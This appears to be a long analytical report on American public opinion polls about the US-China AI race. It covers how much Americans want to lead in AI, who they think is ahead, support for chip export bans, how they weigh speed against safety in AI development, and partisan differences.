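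In 2023, 66% of Americans wanted the United States to share world leadership and 22% wanted it to be the dominant leader, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*. But those who chose sharing may have been thinking of Britain or Japan rather than China. In 2025, 82% told the Council that American interests in Asia are too extensive to accept a single dominant power there, and Democrats (79%) were nearly as likely as Republicans (84%) to say so.

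A survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, found that 47% of Americans think China has already overtaken the United States or will do so within five years. Respondents said they would view being overtaken negatively, but 62% said their own lives would not get worse if China became the more powerful country. Carnegie concludes that this "casts doubt" on whether the public would make significant sacrifices to stay ahead.

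That conclusion seems right for costs people would notice, such as higher bills. But people can also pay for things that don't affect their own lives, as many do through taxes that fund the armed forces. The question was also about power in general. If respondents came to believe that a Chinese lead in AI would expose American banks or power grids to attack, they would find it harder to say their lives would not get worse. For now, most people seem to want American primacy but not to think their own well-being depends on it.

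### What leaders could do with this support

Americans would accept a long competition with China as long as it didn't seem to be heading for war. They would also accept negotiations without being convinced that China is trustworthy. In 2020, majorities of both parties backed arms control talks with China even though its average thermometer rating had just fallen to 32, then a record low. In 2026, 71% of Americans had little or no confidence in Xi, and 57% preferred cooperation and engagement with China. Those figures come from different surveys, but together they imply that at least a quarter of the public distrusts Xi and still wants to work with China. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September are consistent with these views, because neither requires much trust in China.

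A policy would be harder to defend if it openly accepted Chinese superiority, or if it accepted war as a way to prevent it. Most of what the two governments might do about AI lies between those extremes, where Americans haven't expressed clear preferences. Their goals are most likely to clash over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A conflict there could force a president to choose between avoiding war and protecting the American lead in AI. Americans rate both goals highly, but the Chicago Council's questions did not require them to choose between the two.

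## How much Americans want to lead in AI

About three-quarters of Americans say it is at least somewhat important for their country to lead the world in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. Headlines differ on how strong public support is, mostly because pollsters count different answers as support. More Americans think China is ahead than think the United States is. The competitive policy with the widest support is withholding advanced chips from China, which slows China down without requiring the United States to develop AI faster.

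### Four ways of asking

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked how important it is, if at all, that the United States leads the world in developing AI. Twenty-two percent answered "extremely important", 21% "very", 34% "somewhat", 13% "not too" and 9% "not at all" (*Topline questionnaire*, 2026). Pew's headline figure of 43% combines the first two answers.

RAND, a research organization, asked 2,000 people in spring 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% gave a score of 6 or more. That includes 56% who gave at least an 8, 44% who gave a 9 or 10, and 37% who gave a 10. The word "crucial" in the title is defensible because a majority gave at least an 8, but a score of 6 is a weak basis for the word, since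 it is only one step above the midpoint.

Gallup surveyed Americans about AI in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group that works on American technological competitiveness. In the survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85% thought a global competition for the most advanced AI was already underway (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

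The lowest figure, probably 50%, comes from a May 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters for American Compass, a conservative think tank. Respondents could say that "winning the AI race" was very important, somewhat important or not important. They could also say they weren't sure, or that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. The summary of American Compass' *AI and China Survey* (2026) gives the share who called winning important as 54%, but the survey's text and chart give it as 50%. The lower number is probably correct, because the chart's results for Democrats, independents and Republicans also average about 50% if the three groups are of similar size.

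| Survey | Answers offered | Strongest support | All support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Five, from "extremely" to "not at all" important | 43% (extremely or very) | 77% |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Scores from 0 to 10 | 44% (9 or 10) | 72% (6 or more) |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | | | 79% |
| American Compass, May 2026 | Three levels of importance, "not a race", "not sure" | 32% (very) | 50% |

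The first three surveys probably measured much the same opinion. Pew could have reported that 77% want to lead, and RAND that 44% do. The American Compass result looks different because 25% of voters chose "not a race" and 15% weren't sure. Of the remaining 60%, five in six said that winning was important. Many of the voters who chose "not a race" would probably have told Pew that leading is "somewhat important", the closest option it offered to their view. Something similar happened when the Chicago Council let people choose both engaging China and limiting its power.

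People can want their country to lead in AI and still want it to work with others. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies, and only 14% independently.

More Americans value leadership in technology generally than in AI. In 2025, 58% told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that maintaining the US technological edge was a very important goal for relations with China, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents. That is 15 points more than the share who called AI leadership extremely or very important a year later. The gap may be partly due to the Council's mention of China and partly to the passage of time. But Americans have also become less fond of AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll in which net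 sentiment toward AI in the United States fell from strongly positive to barely positive within two years. Some people who want the US to lead in technology may care less about leading in AI because they have doubts about it.

### Who Americans think is ahead

In Pew's June survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called the two about equal and 33% weren't sure. In Gallup's survey a year earlier, which didn't name China, the share who said the United States was moving ahead of other countries was also 12%, while 22% said it was falling behind, 34% said it was keeping pace and 32% didn't know.

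Many Americans don't expect their country's position in AI to improve. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that 15% of respondents in the same Gallup survey were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. It contrasts this with the nearly half of Americans who thought in 1965 that their country was ahead of Russia in space. The AI question was about the future and the 1965 question about the present, but comparing present views doesn't narrow the gap, since 12% see the United States moving ahead in AI now.

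The Carnegie survey described earlier found even more people impressed by China. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents thought China had a technological advantage, while 42% thought it had an economic one. The survey asked respondents to pick the areas in which China leads, which may have encouraged them to name at least one. Technology also covers much more than AI, so some respondents could have been thinking of electric cars or high-speed trains instead.

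Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in June 2026. The Next Web reports that clear majorities in 11 of those countries, including Canada, Britain and France, said China was ahead in AI capability and innovation. The United States was one of the four exceptions, and according to Futurism, 51% of Americans said their own country was ahead.

The two polls took place in the same month, but Public First's 51% is hard to reconcile with Pew's 12%. If Public First left out "about equal" and "not sure", which 51% of Pew's respondents chose, 39 of those 51 points would have had to go to the United States to raise its share from 12% to 51%. Yet the Pew respondents who picked a side chose China by three to one. The different samples may matter, and so may the word "innovation", which Americans might associate with their own companies. Pew's figure deserves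 more weight because it comes from a probability panel and its full wording is public, but the true level of confidence in American AI could well be higher than 12%.

Most measurements put American AI modestly ahead of China's. SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026) summarizes Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found in April that the American lead had nearly disappeared, with the gap between the two countries' best models on hard benchmarks down to a few percentage points. Such gaps shrink partly because both countries' models approach the maximum score on a test. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China makes the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but they are some months behind the strongest American models.

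The 36% of Americans who think China is ahead in AI are wrong about the best models, and the 18% who see rough equality are closer to the truth. Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the mistake. Pew Research Center found that 36% of chatbot users and 36% of non-users thought China was ahead, though 16% of users thought the United States was, compared with 9% of non-users.

Trump's assurances may not have had much effect either. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports that he said "We're leading China. We want to keep it that way" on the day Pew published its results. Only 17% of Republicans had said in June that the United States was ahead. Their doubts don't obviously harm his policy, because a politician can argue for speed either to protect a lead or to catch up.

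### Whether falling behind makes people want to race

Believing that China is ahead could make people more eager to race, or it could convince them that the race is lost or hardly matters. Pew asked Americans how much they want the United States to lead and who they think is ahead, but its published results don't show how answers to the two questions are related. Going by the totals alone, the 36% who think China is ahead could all be among the 43% who strongly want the United States to lead, or none of them could be.

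Differences between groups weakly suggest that some Americans who think China is ahead have become resigned to it. Women were more likely than men to say China was ahead (41% against 31%) and less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (36% against 50%). Democrats differed from Republicans in the same way. But both differences could have other causes. For instance, Democrats see China as less of an enemy, and few of them want to give Trump a victory in a contest he has championed. People who don't care who wins also have less reason to insist that the US is ahead.

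Chivvis and colleagues' survey is better evidence, though it covers national power in general rather than AI. Nearly three-quarters of respondents expected China to overtake the United States at some point or thought it already had. Yet 54% said this would not affect their own lives, and only 14% expected their lives to get much worse. Still, three-quarters said American power and influence were important to them, so "resigned" may be too strong.

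Telling people about a possible advantage seems to raise support for military AI. In the Reagan Institute's November 2025 survey, 27% said that using more AI in US military systems was a good idea, up from 20% in 2023. According to Liberty Nation, an opinion site, the figure rose to 38% when respondents heard that experts believe AI could give the United States a strategic advantage. The message was about what America could gain, so it didn't test the effect of fear. Some respondents may also have been going along with a one-sided prompt, and even after hearing it, most did not endorse the idea.

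RAND's data suggest that many Americans want to lead in AI for reasons other than fear of China. With age, sex and education held constant, people more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans are attracted by the opportunities AI offers. Wanting to lead for that reason would mean supporting an AI race, but not necessarily an arms race. This is only a correlation, though, and people who like new technology probably both know more about AI and want their country to be good at it.

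Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that 68% of adults considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in June 2026, up from 60% a year earlier. If familiarity itself created support, support should now be growing. But optimism about AI's effect on jobs, productivity and the economy fell over the same period, the opposite of what RAND's account of opportunity would predict. Pew has published only one result for its leadership question, so it can't be used to tell whether the desire to lead has risen or fallen.

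Advocates of an AI arms race could appeal to Americans' existing fears. In RAND's survey, 38% rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 10 out of 10. When American Compass asked voters what worried them about China's progress, hacking and surveillance ranked above manufacturing. Gallup found in 2025 that 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades. But only 37% thought that advances in AI would make national security risks better, while 41% thought they would make them worse. Public support for an arms race depends on people believing that their own side's progress protects them, and Americans are divided on that.

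### Keeping chips from China

Americans are much more united about what to withhold from China. In 2025, the Chicago Council found that 68% supported banning sensitive high-tech sales to China. In a November 2024 poll by Morning Consult and the industry group TechNet, which Axios reported, 62% said they would ban exports of AI products to hostile foreign countries.

American Compass gave respondents arguments for and against selling AI chips to China, then asked whether to sell them or prohibit their sale. It then let respondents on either side switch to a compromise, which was to sell only chips a year or two behind the most advanced. In the end, 58% wanted to prohibit all sales, 33% would sell only the less advanced chips, and 9% would sell the best ones.

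The question's wording favored a total ban by ending with its supporters' argument that China would never let an American company control its market anyway. American Compass also campaigns for a total ban. But the 58% rejected a compromise that was easy to accept, and slanted wording is unlikely to explain a majority as large as the 91% against selling the best chips. The share who want a total ban is much less certain than the opposition to selling the most advanced chips.

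American Compass asked voters who favored some restriction on exports which argument they found most compelling, and relatively few chose the one about winning the race. Among those who would ban all exports, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime, while 17% chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. Among those who would sell older chips, 29% chose the argument that China steals technology from American companies, and 18% chose the race argument. In both groups, more people said that none of the arguments was good than chose the race argument.

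People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy can support a chip ban, including those who want America to dominate and those who think AI is too dangerous to spread. The 58% figure shows that a majority is willing to treat China as an adversary in this one field, but not that a majority wants faster development. By 66% to 12%, the same voters said Trump should seek more economic cooperation in Beijing rather than take a hard line that would separate the two economies. They may hold both views partly because 70% think the Communist Party controls China's companies as well as its military, so that helping one can help the other, which is a much stronger reason to worry about selling chips than about selling soybeans.

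Support for the broader ban on high-tech sales has been slipping. Between 2024 and 2025 it fell from 78% to 56% among Democrats and from 75% to 65% among independents, while Republicans stayed at about 83%. With the party shares estimated earlier for the Council's 2024 sample, the total for that year comes to

0.30 × 83 + 0.34 × 78 + 0.36 × 75 = 78%

Applying the same shares to 2025 gives 67%, close to the published 68%, so the total probably fell by about ten points in a year. Democrats were turning against tariffs and trade cuts at the same time, and may have come to see technology bans as part of Trump's trade war. But in May 2026, only 12% of Democrats were willing to sell the best AI chips to China.

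Export controls also have no visible cost for most people, since Nvidia loses sales but household bills don't rise. Trade cuts that would raise consumer prices had only half as much support in 2025 as the technology ban. The two policies differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that support for chip bans is weak evidence of how much Americans would pay to stay ahead.

### DeepSeek and American consumers

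Americans who are wary of selling technology to China are often happy to use Chinese technology. RAND notes that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, the app became the most downloaded on both Apple's and Google's stores. A third of American adults were using TikTok, then Chinese-owned, despite years of calls to shut it down on security grounds.

These facts don't prove that anyone is inconsistent. Download rankings count new installations over a short period, so they show curiosity more than lasting use. The third who used TikTok and the 68% who would ban sensitive sales add up to 101%, so the overlap between the two groups could be as small as 1%. Using a Chinese app is also consistent with opposing the sale of American chips to China.

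However, people keep their opinions about a country separate from their choice of software. Public First found that respondents trusted their own country's models most, but most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Americans might likewise use Chinese models they distrust if the models were cheap and worked well. A ban on using them would test public support more than the ban on chips, because it would take something away from Americans as well as from China.

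## What Americans choose when speed is set against safety

When pollsters make Americans choose between developing AI quickly and developing it carefully, most choose careful development, in some polls by about 80% to 20%. The majority shrinks but usually remains when pollsters warn that China might take the lead as a result. These polls measure support for a race better than questions about whether it matters that the US leads, because respondents have to give up either speed or safety.

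### Polls that offer speed or care

Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. Nineteen percent chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations", and 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly directed the poll and drew the sample at random from a national voter file. Most respondents spoke to a live interviewer.

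In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, Americans chose between rules on AI and faster development, in a question that didn't mention China. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The survey's sponsor promotes American competitiveness in technology and had no obvious reason to want this result. In the same survey, 79% called it important to be ahead of other countries in AI, so at least 59% must have wanted both the lead and the rules.

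The polling firm Change Research has asked about this trade-off twice. In March 2025, 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", according to *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. Only 20% preferred fewer rules for the sake of innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. In April 2026, the firm asked 2,702 registered voters a blunter question, about stricter rules that might give China the lead. A majority still chose the rules, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Swartz doesn't say how large the majority was, and the missing figure matters because few other polls state the trade-off so directly.

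The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates more caution in AI development, ran an older poll of 1,040 Americans in June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who feared China had a good reason to choose it.

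The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, commissioned another poll that appeared in March 2026. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the belief that America should lead China in technology. This is weaker evidence than a forced choice, because the same person can hold both views and the comparison doesn't show which they would give up.

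### Polls that stress what China could gain

People who favor a faster race have also commissioned polls. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) describes a May 2024 survey of 2,000 registered voters. The pollster McLaughlin & Associates ran it with Gingrich 360, former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich's company. Respondents first chose between policies that "allow Americans to develop AI technology as quickly as possible" and policies that limit its development. They preferred limits by 66% to 19%.

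Respondents then read that slowing AI in the United States could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader. When asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose Chinese leadership, 36% chose rapid development at home, and 22% didn't know. Respondents were next asked whether the Communist Party would comply with an agreement to limit AI, and then answered the survey's opening question again. Support for speed had risen to 33%, and support for limits had fallen to 50%.

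That is a large shift for a few sentences of argument. Still, half the voters wanted limits, although only 36% had called rapid American development the greater risk. At least 14% therefore wanted limits without holding that view. America's New Majority Project reasonably concludes that the Chinese threat can reduce support for restrictions but that rapid development remains a minority position.

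In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or imposing strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Forty-three percent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% said strict regulation was, and 23% weren't sure. The question included a bad consequence of strict regulation but none of limited regulation, so it favored the case for speed.

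The polls differ in how many people didn't pick a side, which makes their headline figures hard to compare. The last column of the table shows the percentage who gave the cautious answer among those who did pick a side.

| Question | Stated cost of caution | Caution | Speed | Caution among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | None, but the other option offers a lead over China | 80% | 19% | 81% |
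| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, first time | None | 66% | 19% | 78% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% | 76% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, second time | China could lead, according to an earlier question | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might lead | 43% | 33% | 57% |

### How much the wording matters

Almost nobody opposes being careful, and Fox News contrasted "careful" with "rapid" development without mentioning the drawbacks of careful development. Its cautious option also mentioned only risks within the United States, so respondents didn't have to consider what China might do with a lead. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which makes faster development sound like removing a protection people already have. An advocate of a race could reasonably object that such questions measure the appeal of safety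 when it requires giving up almost nothing.

But the word "careful" can't explain the whole majority. The opening question in the Gingrich poll didn't use it or mention any danger from AI, yet respondents chose limits by 47 points. If anything, the question's wording favored the fast option, which would "allow Americans" to do something, while the other would limit them.

Sponsors can influence results by choosing the questions and deciding what to publish, and campaigners then collect the results that suit them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites the Gallup figures in a memo on public demand for a crackdown on technology companies. But the sponsors of these polls have different aims, and it's unlikely that Fox News, Gingrich's company and a group promoting American competitiveness all set out to show that voters prefer caution. Their agreement is good evidence that more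 people lean toward caution than toward speed, but poor evidence of how large the majority is, because pollsters with different politics can still leave out the same thing.

The majority for safety is much smaller when the wording mentions a downside to choosing it. The two questions that follow or contain a warning about China have the lowest figures in the table, 60% and 57%, while the others range from 76% to 90%. The surveys also differ in date and sample, but those differences can't explain the drop in the Gingrich poll, which asked the same people the same question twice.

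Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal had an objective (innovation or safety), a regulator (government or technology companies) and a level (national or international). The 14,239 respondents lived in seven countries, including the United States, and read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks before choosing. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (about 56% versus 44%).

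This understates how often people prefer safety when it is at stake. If the researchers assigned the features independently, both proposals in half of the pairs had the same objective, and respondents had to decide on other grounds. With p as the share who pick safety when the two proposals differ on it,

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × p = 0.56

p = 0.62

The preference for safety was stronger in the United States than in most of the seven countries, so the American figure is probably above 62% but below the 80% that Fox News found. People seem to care less about safety when it is one feature among several than when a pollster asks only about safety.

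The alternatives in a survey question affect people's answers at least as much as the adjectives do. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. In it, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was the milder option of mandatory safety standards.

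Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could support both, and many who endorsed a pause would probably settle for regulation. Only 5% of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible", so support for some kind of restraint is much firmer than support for stopping.

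The AI Policy Institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found 59% to 78% support. It takes this as evidence that the result doesn't depend on framing. But the 43% in the Napolitan poll is well below that range, so one sponsor's eight wordings don't cover all the reasonable ways to ask.

In the Chicago Council's July 2026 survey, 40% of respondents said they didn't know enough about AI to weigh its risks against its benefits. Yet only 1% of voters gave no answer to the Fox News question, which had no "not sure" option. Some of the 80% probably had no opinion until the interviewer asked for one, and they might change their minds easily.

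Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly, so better-informed people would not necessarily choose speed. In RAND's survey, people more familiar with AI also wanted American leadership more strongly. Greater knowledge may therefore increase the number of people who want both American leadership and regulation.

### Why caution appeals

More Americans now think AI is not worth its risks, so slowing it down may not feel like much of a sacrifice. El Baz and Bach report that in July 2026, 39% thought the social and political risks of AI were not worth its economic, technological and scientific benefits, up from 27% in 2025. Only 21% thought they were.

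In the same survey 52% said there was not enough regulation of advanced technologies like AI, 16% said there was just enough and 15% said there was too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* gives a higher figure from February and March 2026, when 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The difference mostly reflects how the two surveys handled people without an opinion. Almost everyone in the Annenberg survey picked an answer, while 16% told the Chicago Council that they didn't know enough. Among those who did answer the Council,

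52 / (52 + 16 + 15) = 63%

wanted more regulation, which is almost the same result. The share who told the Council they didn't know enough had been 37% a year earlier. As more people formed an opinion, more of them came to think that regulation was insufficient.

Hardly any Americans think AI is developing too slowly. In a March 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% said it was advancing too fast, 26% said the pace was right and 2% said it was too slow. But 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic, which means many of those who want a slower pace don't expect AI to end badly. The 2% may be the most discouraging figure in these polls for supporters of a race, because they have to persuade people who are at best content with the present speed.

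Rising concern about AI is likely to increase demand for caution. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety among people who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, while left-right ideology made no difference. In Fox News polls, the share of voters who were extremely or very concerned about AI rose from 56% in May 2023 to 63% in December 2025. Gallup reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years.

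Voters agree much less about who should slow AI down. When Fox News asked whom they trusted most to regulate it, 28% named the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while another 11% wanted no regulation. Specific safeguards can still attract broad support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 adults favored independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. People agree more easily on a test than on who should run it, and the test is easier to support when no delay is mentioned.

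### Four possible outcomes

Survey questions about speed and safety usually describe only what the United States would do, but the outcome also depends on China. Both countries could race, only the United States could slow down, only China could slow down, or both could. The table matches each outcome with the questions closest to it.

| Outcome | Closest questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | The fast options in the Fox News and America's New Majority Project polls | 19% at first, 33% after a warning about China |
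| Only the United States slows | Strict rules that might give China the lead, in Swartz and the Napolitan News Service poll | A majority in the former, 43% to 33% in the latter |
| Only China slows | A total ban on selling AI chips to China, in the American Compass survey | 58% |
| Both slow | Using the American lead to keep any country from building powerful AI, as reported by TIME | 50%, against 23% for outpacing China |

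The cautious options in the Fox News and Gallup polls don't specify whether China would slow down too, so they could mean either a slowdown by both countries or unilateral restraint, which is slowing or limiting American AI whatever China does. The Future of Life Institute's question about a pause doesn't specify this either. Taken literally, the pause is unilateral restraint, but some respondents may have assumed it would be worldwide.

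Slowing only China would appeal to people who want both safety and an American lead. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked people which of two approaches they preferred for keeping the American lead over China. Forty-five percent chose export controls and security requirements to restrict China's progress, while 25% chose subsidies and lighter regulation to speed up American development. The other 30% weren't sure.

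How someone ranks the four outcomes determines what kind of agreement they would support. Some people would most like China to slow down alone and least like the United States to slow down alone. They will want the United States to go fast whatever China does. If both sides rank the outcomes this way, each races even though both would be better off slowing down together, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

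Other people would most like both countries to slow down, but would rather race than have the United States slow down alone. They would accept limits if they were confident that China was keeping to them, so they need reliable inspection more than persuasion. A third view is that fast development is dangerous whoever does it, so the United States should slow down even if China does not.

The Fox News majority could include people with either of the last two views. The polls by Change Research and Napolitan suggest that many Americans would accept some risk from slowing alone, since respondents chose regulation after hearing that China might take the lead. However, both questions presented falling behind as a possibility, which is easier to accept than a certainty, and neither poll described what a Chinese lead would mean for Americans.

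### Limits that would bind both countries

Pollsters have asked very little about mutual limits on AI. Nobody seems to have asked a national sample whether the United States should pause or slow down if China does the same. The closest question is about weapons.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides, which experts from each side had reviewed, before giving their views. According to CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, 74% favored a proposal for the United States to work toward a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it.

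This result is stronger because respondents also considered arguments against the treaty. One was that limits on the United States and its allies could give an upper hand to enemies who used such weapons. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, so at least 34% must have found the argument about enemies convincing and still supported the treaty. People can take the risk of cheating seriously and still support an agreement, especially one that includes enforcement.

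Distrust of China doesn't determine whether Americans favor speed or safety. In the Gingrich poll, 74% had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, and only 4% had a great deal. American voters would therefore have little faith in a promise from Beijing. Their distrust is less of an obstacle to a treaty that relies on inspections or penalties instead, though the poll had no question about either.

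Support for international action is weaker when the proposal is vague. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. In the same poll, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, which means many of the voters who prioritized safeguards still wanted the United States to regulate AI independently.

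Lundgren and Tallberg also found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, although respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international regulation. Across the seven countries combined, the preference for international regulation was stronger for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace. A treaty on autonomous weapons may therefore be easier to support than general rules on AI, because the danger from other countries is easier to see.

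Some other polls seem more favorable to cooperation, but they don't cover cooperation with China. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favor of coordinating with allies on standards and 26% against. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important and disliked the idea of Chinese dominance. Yet they trusted multinational and public-private partnerships more than their own government to manage advanced AI. A multinational partnership could consist entirely of American allies, so neither result shows support for limits shared with China.

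### How arguments about a race change opinion

Experiments can show whether talk of a race makes people more willing to join one. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early test, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019. That was almost four years before ChatGPT, and Americans had a much better opinion of China then than they have had since.

All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random:

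- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

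Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both the statement on military investment and the one on cooperation. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so people's views on military investment were almost unrelated to their views on cooperation. Only the Musk article clearly changed opinion, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking article also warned of war, and it is unclear why it did not have the same effect. The speaker may have mattered, or the appeal to humanity may have distracted readers from the policy choice.

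The nationalist article had little effect, but the warning about China in the Gingrich poll moved 14% of voters toward speed. GovAI's comparison group had already read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measured only the added effect of a nationalist argument. In the Gingrich poll, many people may not have been thinking about China until the survey mentioned it. Most of the effect may come from mentioning the rivalry at all, and further argument may add little.

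The Gingrich poll is a weaker test in other ways. It had no comparison group, and asking a question again after a one-sided warning can suggest to people that they should change their answer. In politics, voters would hear both sides more than once.

Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that the United States needs data centers to compete with countries like China. One accepted construction but demanded that consumers and the environment be protected and that technology companies pay their share. It scored a net +44. The other called for slowing or stopping construction and scored only +4. Other differences between the messages may have contributed, but the gap fits the earlier finding that support for a ban falls sharply when people can choose standards instead. Opponents of an arms race may do better by proposing conditions on American AI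 than by asking voters to give up the competition.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in a simulated race, whereas the studies above asked people to judge one from outside. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe choices depended on early behavior, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind, as well as on taste for risk. A model with four strategies reproduced the effect. In that model, competition can reward players who switch to unsafe development in response to their rival.

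The game is much simpler than national politics, but it gives a reason to doubt that most voters would still favor caution after a visible defeat. In the Fox News poll, the share of voters who chose speed was about half the share of Americans who told Pew Research Center six months later that China was ahead in AI. Many people who think their country is behind evidently don't want it to rush. But being behind has not yet harmed them in any way they would notice, and a cyberattack by a more capable Chinese AI system could suddenly change that.

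## Differences by party, age, sex and education

Republicans and Democrats disagree much more about China than about how carefully to develop AI. Younger adults see China as less of a danger than older adults do, and those under 30 are less than half as likely as those 65 and over to think leading in AI is very important. An AI race that depended on fear of China would therefore draw most of its support from one party and from older voters, while a policy of caution could win support from both parties.

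### The party gap on China

In January 2026, 44% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats called China an enemy of the United States, according to Silver and Clancy. This 30-point gap was 33 points in spring 2021 and has stayed between 23 and 33 points since, because alarm has mostly risen and fallen in both parties at once.

Disagreement between Democrats and Republicans over what to do about China has grown quickly. In earlier decades, support for friendly cooperation was generally above 60% in every party, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026). By 2024 it had fallen to 47% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans. In 2025 it rose to 66% among Democrats and 33% among Republicans, the widest gap since the Council first asked the question in 2006.

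The gap has since narrowed because Republicans moved. Their support for engagement rose ten points to about 43%, the highest since 2019, according to 央广网's *57%美国民众支持对华友好合作* (2026), a Chinese state radio report on the Council's latest survey. Kafura puts support at 72% among liberal Democrats and 64% among moderate and conservative ones. The survey's results on AI regulation, given below, imply that about 63% of Democrats are liberals, so the figure for the whole party is

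0.63 × 72 + 0.37 × 64 = 69%

and the gap is about 26 points.

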